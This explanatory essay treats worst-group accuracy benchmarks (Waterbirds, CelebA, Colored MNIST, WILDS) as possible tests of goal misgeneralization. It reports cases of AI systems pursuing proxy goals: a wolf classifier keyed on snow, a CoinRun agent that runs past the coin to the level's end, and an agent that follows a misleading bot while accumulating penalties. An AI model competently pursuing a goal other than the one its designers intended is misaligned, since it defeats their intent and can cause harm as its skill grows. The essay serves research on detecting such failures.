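# Worst-group accuracy benchmarks as tests for pursuit of a wrong goal

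## What the benchmarks measure and what a wrong goal is

Worst-group accuracy is a way of scoring a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs or written comments into categories. The evaluator splits the test set into groups, measures accuracy in each one, and reports the lowest figure instead of the average. Machine learning researchers use the score mostly to catch models that rely on something that merely accompanies the right answer, such as the background of a photograph when the task is to name the animal in it. People who work on AI safety are also interested in these failures because they want to know when training has given a system a goal its designers did not intend. A model that sorts animals by their backgrounds looks, at least on the surface, like a small case of that.

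### Wolves, huskies and snow

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a paper about a tool that shows which parts of an input a classifier's prediction depends on, gives a well-known example. It trains a classifier to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, using twenty pictures chosen by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, a simple linear model, and its input was the first pooling layer of an image network that Google had already trained. On sixty more pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light patch at the bottom of the frame and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

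Researchers deliberately built a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture, to test whether people would notice. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the two errors were a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. Ten students, more than a third of this small sample, said they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, and twelve mentioned snow or the background as something it might be using. When the students saw the same pictures with the part that had driven each prediction marked, three still trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned the snow.

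Most of the vocabulary for the benchmarks can be read off this example. The *label* is the right answer attached to a picture, here wolf or husky. The *intended feature* is the property the designers want the model to use, the animal itself (papers also say core feature). The *proxy feature* is a property that goes with the label in training but is not what the label is about, in this case snow (papers also say spurious feature or shortcut). A *group* is all the examples that share one label and one value of the proxy feature, so the wolf task has four:

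| | Snow in the picture | No snow in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| **Wolf** | In the training set; output "wolf", right | Absent from the training set; output "husky", wrong |
| **Husky** | Absent from the training set; output "wolf", wrong | In the training set; output "husky", right |

The top right and bottom left cells are *conflict groups*, where the proxy feature points to the wrong label. On the ten pictures the students saw, the classifier's accuracy was 80% and its *worst-group accuracy* was zero. Each conflict group had only one picture, so the zero illustrates the score but is weak evidence about the classifier, though the sixty pictures fit the same pattern.

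Why would training produce such a thing? The usual procedure is *average-loss training* (its technical name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM). It searches for the parameters θ of a model f that minimise

(1/n) · Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

where x_i is the i-th training picture, y_i its label, n the number of pictures, and ℓ a penalty that grows as the output gets further from the label. Nothing in the formula refers to animals. On Ribeiro and colleagues' twenty pictures, a rule that responds to snow and a rule that responds to wolves earn the same average. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe the general situation this way: two settings of the parameters both do well on the training data and differ on the test data, and which one comes out depends on chance and on the *inductive biases* of the model, meaning its tendency to settle on some solutions rather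 than others. In the wolf case the bias is not hard to guess at. The first layers of an image network mostly register edges and patches of colour, and from those a white ground is much easier to pick up than the shape of a muzzle. It is quite possible that this classifier could not have told a wolf from a husky even with better pictures. Ribeiro and colleagues had no reason to check.

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets later. It is called a *subpopulation shift* when the groups stay the same and only their proportions change. The wolf task is an extreme case because two of the four groups have no training examples but appear in the later data. Without a shift, the classifier's reliance on snow would not have lowered its accuracy.

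This also makes ordinary test accuracy a poor guide here, since the test set usually comes from the same source as the training set and shares its accidental patterns. In another experiment in *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues compared two text classifiers for newsgroup posts, one trained on the raw posts and one on posts from which they had removed many of the features that would not generalise. The classifier trained on raw posts scored higher on the original test split, 94.0% to 88.6%, but lower on a separate set of documents about religion, 57.3% to 69.0%, so choosing by test accuracy would have meant picking the one that generalised worse.

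Such failures also occur without anyone arranging them. Shah and colleagues collect several from medicine. A classifier for skin lesions was more likely to output "malignant" when the photograph contained a ruler. A model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays gave higher predictions for images from hospitals whose patients were in worse health.

### The coin at the end of the level

A classifier produces one output for each input, while an *agent* acts repeatedly in an environment, and each action affects what it observes next. The agent's *policy*, now usually a neural network, is the rule that turns its observations into actions. In *reinforcement learning*, the designers specify a *reward*, a number the agent receives as it acts, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

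The standard example of an agent with the wrong goal comes from *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021). The paper uses CoinRun, a platform game from a benchmark in which a program generates the levels, so that an agent cannot succeed by memorising sequences of moves. The agent starts at the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and receives its reward when it reaches a coin. In the ordinary game the coin is always at the far right end. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 such levels for 200 million time steps, then tested it on levels where the coin was at a random but reachable spot.

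The agent still jumped the obstacles and avoided the enemies, but it ran past the coin to the end of the level. It sometimes touched the coin on the way, apparently by accident.

In terms of the wolf example, the coin is the intended feature, the right-hand end is the proxy, and a level with the coin somewhere else serves as a conflict group. The agent's behaviour provides much more evidence than a single output, and both teams who studied the agent used that extra evidence. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, got the same result, and then made the coin invisible. The agent's reward hardly changed, so it had collected reward in the altered levels by bumping into coins on its way right, not by steering towards them.

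In a later version of their paper, Koch and colleagues examined the network itself. Their training method produces an *actor*, which picks the actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimates were far higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. They also built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall, so an actor following the critic would have stopped there or turned back. Instead, the actor went through the wall and kept going right all 114 times.

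This complicates the usual summary of the experiment, which is that the agent learned to reach the end of the level. That summary fits the first altered levels well, but with the permeable wall, "move right" fits the actor better, while the critic seems to rely on the wall. Each new conflict between features narrows down which proxy the system relies on. An experimenter who stopped after moving the coin would have named the goal slightly wrong, and inferring a goal from a benchmark with only one proxy feature probably risks the same kind of error.

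To test how fragile the failure was, Koch and colleagues also trained agents in games where the coin was placed at random 2, 3, 6 or 11% of the time. Even at 2%, the failure became much rarer. Shah and colleagues instead varied the stretch of the level in which the coin could appear. An agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere, even though it had never encountered one near the start. In this game, a little evidence against the proxy greatly reduced the failure. This is encouraging, but a designer can only supply such evidence for proxies that someone has already thought of.

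The coin was always at the right-hand end in training, so the agent had no way to know which of the two the designers meant, and it seems unfair to call its choice a mistake. Koch and colleagues grant that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pick the coin, but they argue that this is the difficulty, because training data often leave the intended goal undetermined. They add that more realistic environments are likely to contain many such proxies, and that the system will act on one reading or another regardless. The same objection and reply apply to the twenty wolf pictures.

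### Failing at the task and succeeding at another one

Running past the coin is a different kind of failure from falling into a pit. *Goal misgeneralization* means that a system stays competent under distribution shift but acts towards a goal other than the one it was trained for. In *capability misgeneralization*, the system stops acting competently. The same game can show both. In the conference slides for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues compare the moved coin with a version in which they changed the contrast of the agent's view, where the agent's skill failed to carry over. The goal that a misgeneralizing system appears to follow is a *proxy goal*, which calls for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere.

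Pursuing a wrong goal is a separate problem from having a badly written reward. An agent that exploits a badly written reward scores well on it. In CoinRun the reward was correct, since the agent was rewarded for collecting coins and the designers wanted it to collect coins, but the agent scored badly.

The difference matters because the two failures can do different amounts of damage. An incompetent system causes accidents, but a competent one with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach states that are very bad by the designers' standard, and it gets worse as it becomes more skilled. Shah and colleagues demonstrate this on a small scale with an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order,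 it followed the bot and accumulated penalties, although it could observe them. Its reward ended far below the value of about 0 or 1 that acting at random would usually have earned.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) drew the distinction before the experiments were done. It describes a hypothetical agent that learns to find the door in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, the agent may reliably go to the door or reliably go to the red objects. In the second case, as the paper puts it, the agent's capabilities generalise but its objective does not.

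Vladimir Mikulik, one of the paper's co-authors, wrote a short piece on the idea that August. In *2-D Robustness*, Mikulik (2019) proposed that people stop treating robustness as one quantity and use two axes, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the intended objective. More robustness is sometimes worse, because for some systems one might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competent pursuit of the wrong thing. He also acknowledged a problem that remains today, which is that nobody had an obvious way to measure the two axes separately, although performance on and off the training distribution gives a clear measure of robustness as one quantity.

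Neither text used the older name for the idea. The terms "objective robustness" and "capability robustness" come from Hubinger's 2020 post *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*. Following Hubinger, Koch and colleagues called the CoinRun result an *objective robustness failure*. In the later version they changed this to *goal misgeneralization*, a term they took from Rohin Shah, partly to avoid confusion with badly specified rewards. Papers from 2021 and 2022 therefore often use different names for the same phenomenon.

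Researchers have disagreed from the start about whether a classifier can have a wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimised *for* from what it optimises itself. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in because a designer chose its shape, not because the cap searches for ways to do so. They consider image classifiers similar, because training optimises them for low error but they generally carry out no optimisation of their own. On that view, the wolf classifier has a purpose but no goal, so it cannot have a wrong one. Koch and colleagues use a weaker criterion. They credit a system with a goal when describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behaviour, whatever happens inside, and "detect snow" predicts the wolf classifier's outputs very well.

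Commenters on *2-D Robustness* disagreed, without reaching a resolution, about whether an image classifier's failure is one of capability or of objective. One reader called it a pure capability failure, since the classifier has no internal optimiser. Another asked why it would not count as a failure of the objective, if the objective is to classify pandas accurately. A third pointed out that a failure of skill can nearly always be redescribed as a strange preference carried out perfectly, but thought that people can often tell the two apart in practice, for instance by fine-tuning the system and watching what it does.

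### Why the image benchmarks came closest

Between the red-door maze of 2019 and the CoinRun agent of 2021, safety researchers had drawn the distinction but had no experiment to demonstrate it. Koch and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, theirs is the first empirical demonstration of the failure in agents. In the same years, researchers who mostly had other aims were building benchmarks that came quite close to demonstrating it in classifiers. Waterbirds places pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds; a version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, pairs hair colour with gender; Colored MNIST gives handwritten digits a colour that correlates with the label; and some tasks in the WILDS collection score a model separately on subpopulations.

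These benchmarks were built to test robustness and fairness. A developer wants a model that keeps working when the background changes and doesn't work markedly worse for one group of people than for another. Neither purpose requires any view about goals, but the benchmarks have almost the design that a test for a wrong goal needs. Koch and colleagues list three conditions for an agent to misgeneralize its goal. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn real skills, some proxy must track the reward in training, and the proxy and the reward must differ at test time. The builder of a dataset like Waterbirds chooses the proxy, makes it correlate with the label in training, and breaks that correlation in the test set, where the intended answer is known for every picture. With most deployed systems, nobody knows in advance which proxy to look for.

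Unlike the ordinary CoinRun game, Waterbirds includes a small share of conflict examples in its training set, so the data slightly favour the bird over the background. Ambiguous training data therefore cannot explain why a model still relies on the background. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels was enough to make the failure much rarer. The two cases differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that findings about one kind of system apply to the other.

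CoinRun was so persuasive because anyone watching the agent clear every obstacle on its way past the coin could see that it had kept its skills. The benchmarks don't provide a similar stretch of behaviour. When a classifier mislabels a waterbird on land, the only evidence is one wrong label. The model may recognise the bird but still classify by the background, or it may never have learned to recognise the bird, and the label would be the same in both cases.

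Views differ on whether reliance on a proxy feature is a small case of goal misgeneralization or a different phenomenon that lowers the same kind of score. Koch and colleagues, in the 2022 version of their paper, see a resemblance but say that failures of capability and failures of goal are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples as the wolf classifier did. Shah and colleagues say the image cases can be viewed as goal misgeneralization, and their examples include the wolf classifier, with "detect snow" as its goal.

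## Build groups in which the proxy and the label disagree

How strongly a worst-group score can support either view depends on how the dataset was built. Benchmark builders follow roughly the same procedure. They name the intended feature and a proxy, form a group for each combination of proxy value and label, decide how often the proxy and the label agree in the training data, and set aside test data in which the two agree less often.

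Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give the grouping step in general form. If the proxy takes values in a set A and the labels form a set Y, there are |A| × |Y| groups. Two labels and two proxy values give four, as with the wolves and huskies. The training data are then a mixture of the groups,

P = Σ q_g · P_g,

where P_g is the distribution of examples inside group g and q_g is that group's share of the data. A subpopulation shift changes the shares and leaves each P_g alone. Of all the mixtures one could make from these groups, the one with the highest average loss consists entirely of the worst group. A model's loss on that group is therefore a ceiling on its loss under any change in the shares. The ceiling does not hold for a kind of picture that belongs to none of the groups.

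The formula also takes for granted that somebody knows the proxy's value for every test example.

### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST is the easiest recipe to check, because every step is arithmetic. MNIST is a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned it into a two-way task in which the shape of the digit is the intended feature and its colour is the proxy. They treat each image as follows:

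1. Assign a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label y.
3. Take y, flip it with probability p, and colour the digit red if the outcome is 1 and green if it is 0.

The steps are repeated for three *environments*, meaning batches of data from different conditions. Two are for training, with p = 0.2 and p = 0.1, and one is for testing, with p = 0.9. A colour-only rule, which outputs 1 for red and 0 for green, is right whenever step 3 did not flip, which happens with probability 1 − p. A digit-only rule outputs the provisional label and is right whenever step 2 did not flip it.

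| | Training environment 1 | Training environment 2 | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour disagrees with the label | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Accuracy of the colour-only rule | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Accuracy of the digit-only rule | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Even a model that reads every digit perfectly can't get higher training accuracy by using the digit as well as the colour. The two features disagree when exactly one of the flips has happened. In the first environment, only the label was flipped in 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% of images, where the colour is right, and only the colour was flipped in 0.75 × 0.2 = 15%, where the digit is right. In the second environment, the figures are 22.5% and 7.5%. For any p below 0.25, the most accurate rule therefore follows the colour whenever the two disagree, which is the same as always following the colour. The digit would still help the model judge how confident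 to be.

The flipped labels in step 2 cause this. Without them, the digit-only rule would score 100% and colour would be a weaker cue. The flipping also makes a quarter of the test labels wrong, so a model that ignores colour can score at most 75%.

Colored MNIST is also a subpopulation shift in the strict sense. Step 3 depends only on y, so the images with label 1 and green ink contain the same mix of digits in all three environments, and only their share of each environment changes. The colour-only rule scores 100% in the two groups where colour and label agree and 0% in the two conflict groups. The digit-only rule scores 75% in all four. Arjovsky and colleagues score the test environment as a whole, so the colour-only rule still gets 10% there.

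Invariant Risk Minimization uses two training environments because it defines a correlation as spurious when nobody expects it to hold in the future as it did in the past. In its example, 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on green pasture, and 90% of those in another. This difference suggests that pasture isn't part of being a cow. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label with 80% accuracy in one environment and 90% in the other, while the digit's accuracy stays at 75% in both. A learner can use this difference only if it knows which environment each image came from. If someone shuffles equal batches from the two environments together, the learner sees only that colour is right 85% of the time.

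The recipe does not depend on digits or colour. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) rebuilt it with small pictures of clothing and with simple generated shapes. In another version, they left the clothing uncoloured and added patches of noise whose positions depended on the label. In each version, a rule that ignores the proxy can again reach at most 75% accuracy.

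### Waterbirds, CelebA and a list of negations

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by cutting and pasting. They started from a collection of bird photographs in which every bird comes with a mask marking exactly which pixels belong to it. Seabirds and waterfowl (albatrosses, gulls, pelicans, mallards and so on) got the label "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". They then cut each bird out and pasted it onto a scene from a separate collection of places, either water (ocean or natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind are on the matching background and 5% are on the other one. This gives 4,795 training images:

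| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| **Landbird** | 3,498 | 184 |
| **Waterbird** | 56 | 1,057 |

Predicting the label from the background alone would be right for 95% of these images, while always answering "landbird" would be right for 77%.

Sagawa and colleagues put half of each kind of bird on each background in the validation set (the data on which researchers choose settings such as the length of training) and in the test set. The dataset is small, so keeping the training proportions would have left only a handful of waterbirds on land to test with. They could balance the sets because they were making the pictures themselves. They add that a validation set in an ordinary application would probably be as skewed as the training data.

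The celebrity photographs in CelebA come with annotations for attributes such as hair colour and glasses. Sagawa and colleagues took blond hair as the label and the annotated gender as the proxy, and kept the dataset's official split. The 162,770 training images fall into these groups:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| **Not blond** | 71,629 | 66,874 |
| **Blond** | 22,880 | 1,387 |

The proxy works differently in Waterbirds and CelebA, although papers usually present the two datasets side by side. In Waterbirds, the background alone predicts the label well. In CelebA, the rule "women are blond, men are not" is right for only 55% of the training images, while a model that never answers "blond" is right for 85%. Gender only changes the probability of being blond, which is 24% for the women and 2% for the men. Blond men and non-blond women are both nominally conflict groups, but non-blond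 women are the largest group in the dataset, so in practice the group to watch is the blond men.

Gender in CelebA also correlates with many visible features. In a side experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the "male" attribute with "wearing lipstick" and added four attributes they had no reason to suspect, which gave 64 groups. Training to improve the worst of those groups helped the original four groups almost as much as training with the gender annotation had. A low score on blond men thus shows that something associated with men in these photographs misleads the model, but it could be make-up, hair length or something else.

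Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, object to CelebA on other grounds. Its gender annotation is binary and comes from an outside annotator, and they think building a benchmark on it reinforces views that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. They firmly believe that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, though it still appears in much of the literature.

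The third dataset of Sagawa and colleagues shows how to apply the recipe to text. In MultiNLI, the task is to tell whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The people paid to write the contradictions often used a negation, so the proxy is whether the second sentence contains *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*. Three labels and two proxy values make six groups. The smallest, in which the second sentence follows and contains a negation, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. The usual split leaves few such pairs to test on. Sagawa and colleagues couldn't make more, so they pooled the public data and redrew the split, with 50% for training, 20% for validation and 30% for testing. This is probably the easiest remedy for anyone working with existing data, but it leaves fewer examples for training.

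### The tasks in WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets whose shifts arise in real applications, such as a change of hospital or camera. Each example has a *domain*, which may be a hospital, a year or a demographic group. The problem is called *domain generalization* when the test domains are absent from the training data. When they are present, it is a subpopulation shift, and the usual aim is to lower the error in the worst domain.

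Only one of the ten tasks, CivilComments, is purely a subpopulation shift by their classification. Five are purely domain generalization, including tumour detection at a new hospital, and worst-group accuracy isn't the natural score for those. The remaining four mix the two settings. They are FMoW, PovertyMap, a set of Amazon reviews whose domains are the reviewers, and Py150, a code-completion task whose domains are software repositories. The three tasks that matter most here compare as follows:

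| Task | What the model predicts | Kind of shift | Groups | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | Subpopulation | 8 demographic identities × 2 labels | Accuracy in the worst group |
| FMoW | Which of 62 kinds of building or land use a satellite image shows | Mixed: later years, same regions | 5 world regions | Accuracy in the worst region |
| PovertyMap | How wealthy a place is, from a satellite image | Mixed: country, and urban or rural | Urban and rural | The lower of the two correlations between prediction and truth |

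CivilComments comes closest to the Waterbirds design. The proxy is a mention of some identity, such as women, Muslims or Black people, and the model does not receive the identity as a separate input at test time. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) lists 269,038 comments for training, 45,180 for validation and 133,782 for testing. A comment can belong to more than one group, like an example in Koh and colleagues' paper that mentions both Black and LGBT people. Researchers sometimes merge the eight identities into one, and then about 16% of the training comments that mention an identity are toxic, against 8% of the rest. As with gender in CelebA, the proxy changes the odds, but "toxic" is never the best guess from the proxy alone. A model that never answers "toxic" is right for 89% of the training comments.

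FMoW groups images by region alone, and no region predicts a particular kind of building the way a lake predicts a waterbird. The regions differ in how many training examples they have. Of 76,863 training images, 34,816 come from Europe and 1,582 from Africa. The test images were also taken in later years. A model may do badly on Africa because it was trained on few African buildings, and fixing that wouldn't necessarily mean training the model to ignore the region. FMoW has no group in which a proxy conflicts with the label, so a low worst-region score is poor evidence that the model learned a proxy, let alone a goal. The same is true of PovertyMap, which has no discrete labels for a proxy to contradict.

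A later version of WILDS added unlabelled data to eight of the datasets. According to its website, the labelled data and the scores did not change, so older and newer results are directly comparable.

### Whether the proxy beats, ties with or loses to the intended feature

All of these datasets contain a test in which the proxy misleads, but they differ in what the training data favour. Later judgements about goals depend on that difference. One can see the difference by comparing two idealised rules on the training data, the best that uses only the proxy and the best that uses only the intended feature. The figures assume that the labels are correct, except for Colored MNIST.

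| Training data | Proxy only | Intended feature only | Result for the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 80% and 90% | 75% | Beats |
| Wolves in snow | 100% | 100% | Ties |
| CoinRun, ordinary levels | Always reaches the coin | Always reaches the coin | Ties |
| Waterbirds | 95% | 100% | Loses |
| CelebA | 85% | 100% | Loses |

In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the training labels better than digit shape does, so using colour improves the training score. More data or a better optimiser would not help, because the model with the lowest average loss on the pooled training images relies on colour. This looks a lot like a badly written reward. Even if the loss formula is fine and the fault lies in the sampling and the corrupted labels, the model is trained on the formula and the data together, and the combination favours colour. If a network trained on Colored MNIST relies on colour,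 this shows that training optimised the score, but it is little evidence about whether networks drift towards proxies when nothing in training favours them.

In the wolf example and the ordinary CoinRun levels, the proxy rule and the intended rule score equally well, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. A failure here is evidence about the model's inductive biases, but, as with the coin, it is harder to call it an error.

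In the Waterbirds and CelebA data, the intended feature predicts the label better than the proxy does. The background doesn't match the bird in 240 Waterbirds training images, and on new images drawn in the training proportions, a rule that used only the bird would score five points higher than one that used only the background. A model that relies on the background therefore does worse than it could even on the measure it was trained on.

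Two things weaken that conclusion. The first is that a large network can memorise exceptions, so the rule "go by the background, except in these 240 pictures" also scores 100% on the training set. In the standard training runs of Sagawa and colleagues, the networks fitted at least 99.9% of the training examples in even the worst group and still did badly on new examples from it. A proxy that scores worse than the intended rule on the training distribution may therefore match it on the training sample once the network has memorised the exceptions.

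The other difficulty is that the 100% for the bird-only rule assumes that the bird is easy to make out. When it isn't, the background is legitimate evidence. Among the training pictures with a land background, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1, so a model that weighs its evidence correctly should answer "landbird" unless the bird itself favours "waterbird" by more than that. Those odds don't hold in the balanced test set. Some errors on waterbirds on land could therefore come from a model that has the right goal but can't make out the bird and falls back on the training odds. Errors on badly lit photographs of blond men could arise in the same way.

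A builder can move a dataset between the three results by changing how often the label disagrees with the intended feature and how often the proxy disagrees with the label. Without the flipped labels in Colored MNIST, the proxy would be less accurate than the intended feature. If 15% of the labels were flipped, the two would be equally accurate on the pooled data. Without its 240 exceptions, Waterbirds would be a larger version of the wolf task. A report of a low worst-group score should therefore state both rates, which are easy to miss when papers list the datasets in one table as examples of the same problem.

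Those rates alone don't determine how strongly a real network will rely on the proxy. Bell and colleagues argue that this depends on how often the proxy and the label go together, how easy the proxy is to learn, and how easy the intended feature is to learn. Only the first can be calculated from the counts. They built a dataset of animals and plants from Asia and Europe, with continent meant to serve as the proxy, but a simple classifier on top of a trained network's features did no better than chance at telling the continents apart. A model can't rely on a proxy it can't detect in the images, just as a network given Colored MNIST in greyscale can't use color.

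To put a number on the combined effect, Bell and colleagues train the same network twice, once with average-loss training and once with each example weighted in inverse proportion to the size of its group. They then compare how probable the two models make the correct labels in the worst test group:

K = log [ P(labels | images, reweighted model) / P(labels | images, average-loss model) ].

A high K means that the proxy accounts for much of the difficulty. Strengthening the correlation in Waterbirds or adding noise to the birds raised K, and adding noise to the backgrounds lowered it. Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural scenes in place of water and land, had the same K of 1.32, so water seems to play no special part. Anyone designing a new test could run these checks before interpreting a score.

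K does not agree with the comparison of rules. CelebA has the highest K of the datasets discussed here, 2.39, although gender alone gives no better accuracy than always answering "not blond". Colored MNIST, where the proxy gets the best training score, has a K of 0.80 in the version that Bell and colleagues use. This is probably partly because the corrupted labels limit how well even the reweighted model can do, which lowers the ratio. The comparison of rules shows which rule the training score favours, while K measures how much a particular network's performance suffers as a result. Judging whether a model pursues a wrong goal requires the comparison of rules, which people tend to skip.

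### Made data against found data

Waterbirds and Colored MNIST are synthetic, while the WILDS tasks use naturally occurring distribution shifts. CelebA falls in between because it uses photographs that weren't made for the benchmark, but its task has little practical use.

Koh and colleagues grant that synthetic shifts allow clean analysis, because the experimenter changes only one thing, but they warn that the results may not carry over. They cite work in which models that withstood artificial image corruptions did not withstand a change of dataset, and a method that improved robustness on a standard image collection but consistently harmed it on satellite images. Bell and colleagues found similar inconsistency among the benchmarks themselves when they compared published scores for the same training methods. The method that did best on Waterbirds came second-worst on NICO++, a collection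 of ordinary objects photographed in different contexts, and scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were only mildly correlated.

Found data have a selection problem of their own. One criterion for inclusion in WILDS was that the shift cause a substantial drop in performance. Koh and colleagues set aside several candidates where it didn't, including police records of weapon possession across races and places, and object recognition for self-driving cars across locations. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but it means the collection can't be used to estimate how often natural shifts do damage. Even a real gap between groups may have little to do with a proxy. Vision models do worse on photographs of household objects from outside the West, but Bell and colleagues found that K was low for Dollar Street, a dataset of such photographs.

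The larger problem with using found data to test a model's goal is that the intended feature becomes uncertain. In Waterbirds, the species determines the label, whatever the background. In CivilComments, the label records whether human annotators judged a comment toxic. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) warns that those annotations can themselves be biased, and that the regions in FMoW may hide worse performance in smaller areas. Suppose that annotators were quicker to call a comment toxic when it mentioned Muslims. The mention would then help determine the label, and a model that relied on it would be accurately reproducing the annotators' judgement. Its errors in the conflict groups would be hard to count, because some of the labels would be wrong in the same direction as the model's predictions.

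This makes synthetic data better for testing whether a system has learned the proxy instead of the intended feature, though the result may hold only for images of that kind. It doesn't make any of these datasets a test for goals. Bell and colleagues found that MultiNLI scores did not agree with scores on comparable benchmarks as a valid measure's should, and they attributed this to MultiNLI being used for a purpose its builders did not intend. Using Waterbirds as evidence about goals would also put a dataset to a use it wasn't built for.

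## Score each group and read the result

Once the groups exist, the score is a single formula. If Acc_g is the classifier's accuracy on the test examples in group g, then

worst-group accuracy = min_g Acc_g.

Papers usually print an average next to it, and that average depends on a choice of weights. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, give the usual definition, which weights each group by its share of the training set:

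average accuracy = Σ (n_g / n) · Acc_g,

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g and n is the total. Sagawa and colleagues used these weights for Waterbirds because they had balanced its test set. The weighted figure estimates accuracy on new pictures from the same source as the training data, which is what a developer who knew nothing about the groups would have measured.

The choice of group weights can change average accuracy by more than ten points. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Chen and colleagues report that a network trained to minimize average loss on Waterbirds correctly classified 99.3% of landbirds on land, 73.3% of landbirds on water, 72.6% of waterbirds on land and 96.3% of waterbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy is 72.6%, and its average is 97.3% when each group is weighted by its share of the training set. According to *ExMap* (2024), the test set has 2,255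 landbirds and 642 waterbirds on each background, so the same network averages 85.9% when every test image counts equally. Papers report both figures as "average accuracy", so anyone comparing two papers should check which one each uses.

Wei, Narasimhan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts*, point out that the average and the minimum are only the two ends of a range. They propose δ-worst accuracy, which starts from reference shares for the groups and finds the lowest average accuracy over all mixtures within a distance δ of them. At δ = 0 it is the average, and for a large δ it is the worst-group accuracy. If the reference is equal shares and a quarter of the weight may move, the worst mixture for the network above shifts that quarter from landbirds on land to waterbirds on land, and the score is 78.7%. This is useful to someone who knows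 roughly how far the mix of inputs will drift. For judging whether a classifier follows a proxy, though, all four group scores are better, and they take no extra work to compute.

### What simple rules would score

A worst-group score is hard to interpret without knowing what scores a few simple rules would get. On Waterbirds, those scores follow from the group sizes in the training and test sets.

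| Rule | Landbird, land | Landbird, water | Waterbird, land | Waterbird, water | Average, training weights | Average, all test images equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always "landbird" | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Background only | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95.0% | 50.0% |
| Bird only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

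Two of these rules have a worst-group accuracy of zero, but only one uses the background. The other always answers "landbird", whatever the picture shows. Both score zero on waterbirds on land, but on waterbirds on water the background rule scores 100% and the "landbird" rule still scores zero. A zero in one conflict group is therefore evidence for the background rule only if the classifier gets the same kind of bird right on the other background.

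A classifier that knows nothing about the picture can score below 50%. If it has learned only that 23.2% of the training birds are waterbirds, and guesses at that rate, it gets 23.2% of waterbirds right on either background. Chance is also lower when there are more labels. SpuCoSun, a dataset built by Joshi and colleagues, has four kinds of scene as labels and generated objects, such as sports equipment or baked goods, as the proxy, so guessing uniformly gives 25%. Average-loss training scored 29.3% in the worst group, and 21.9% in a version where the objects varied less and were quicker to learn. With two labels, 29.3% would look like the score of a network that is usually misled, but with four it is close to chance.

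### The scores of 2019

Sagawa and colleagues used average-loss training on ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on a large photograph collection. They varied how long they trained it and how strongly they penalised large parameter values. The penalty makes it harder for a network to fit individual examples. The "best of a search" row shows the setting that did best on the validation data.

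| Average-loss training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 94.6% | 25.0% |
| Strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| To convergence | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Best of a search | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |

These networks have nearly the same averages, but their worst-group scores on Waterbirds differ by a factor of nine. Even without group scores, the reference scores would have been a reason for suspicion, because 93.8% is lower than the background rule's score.

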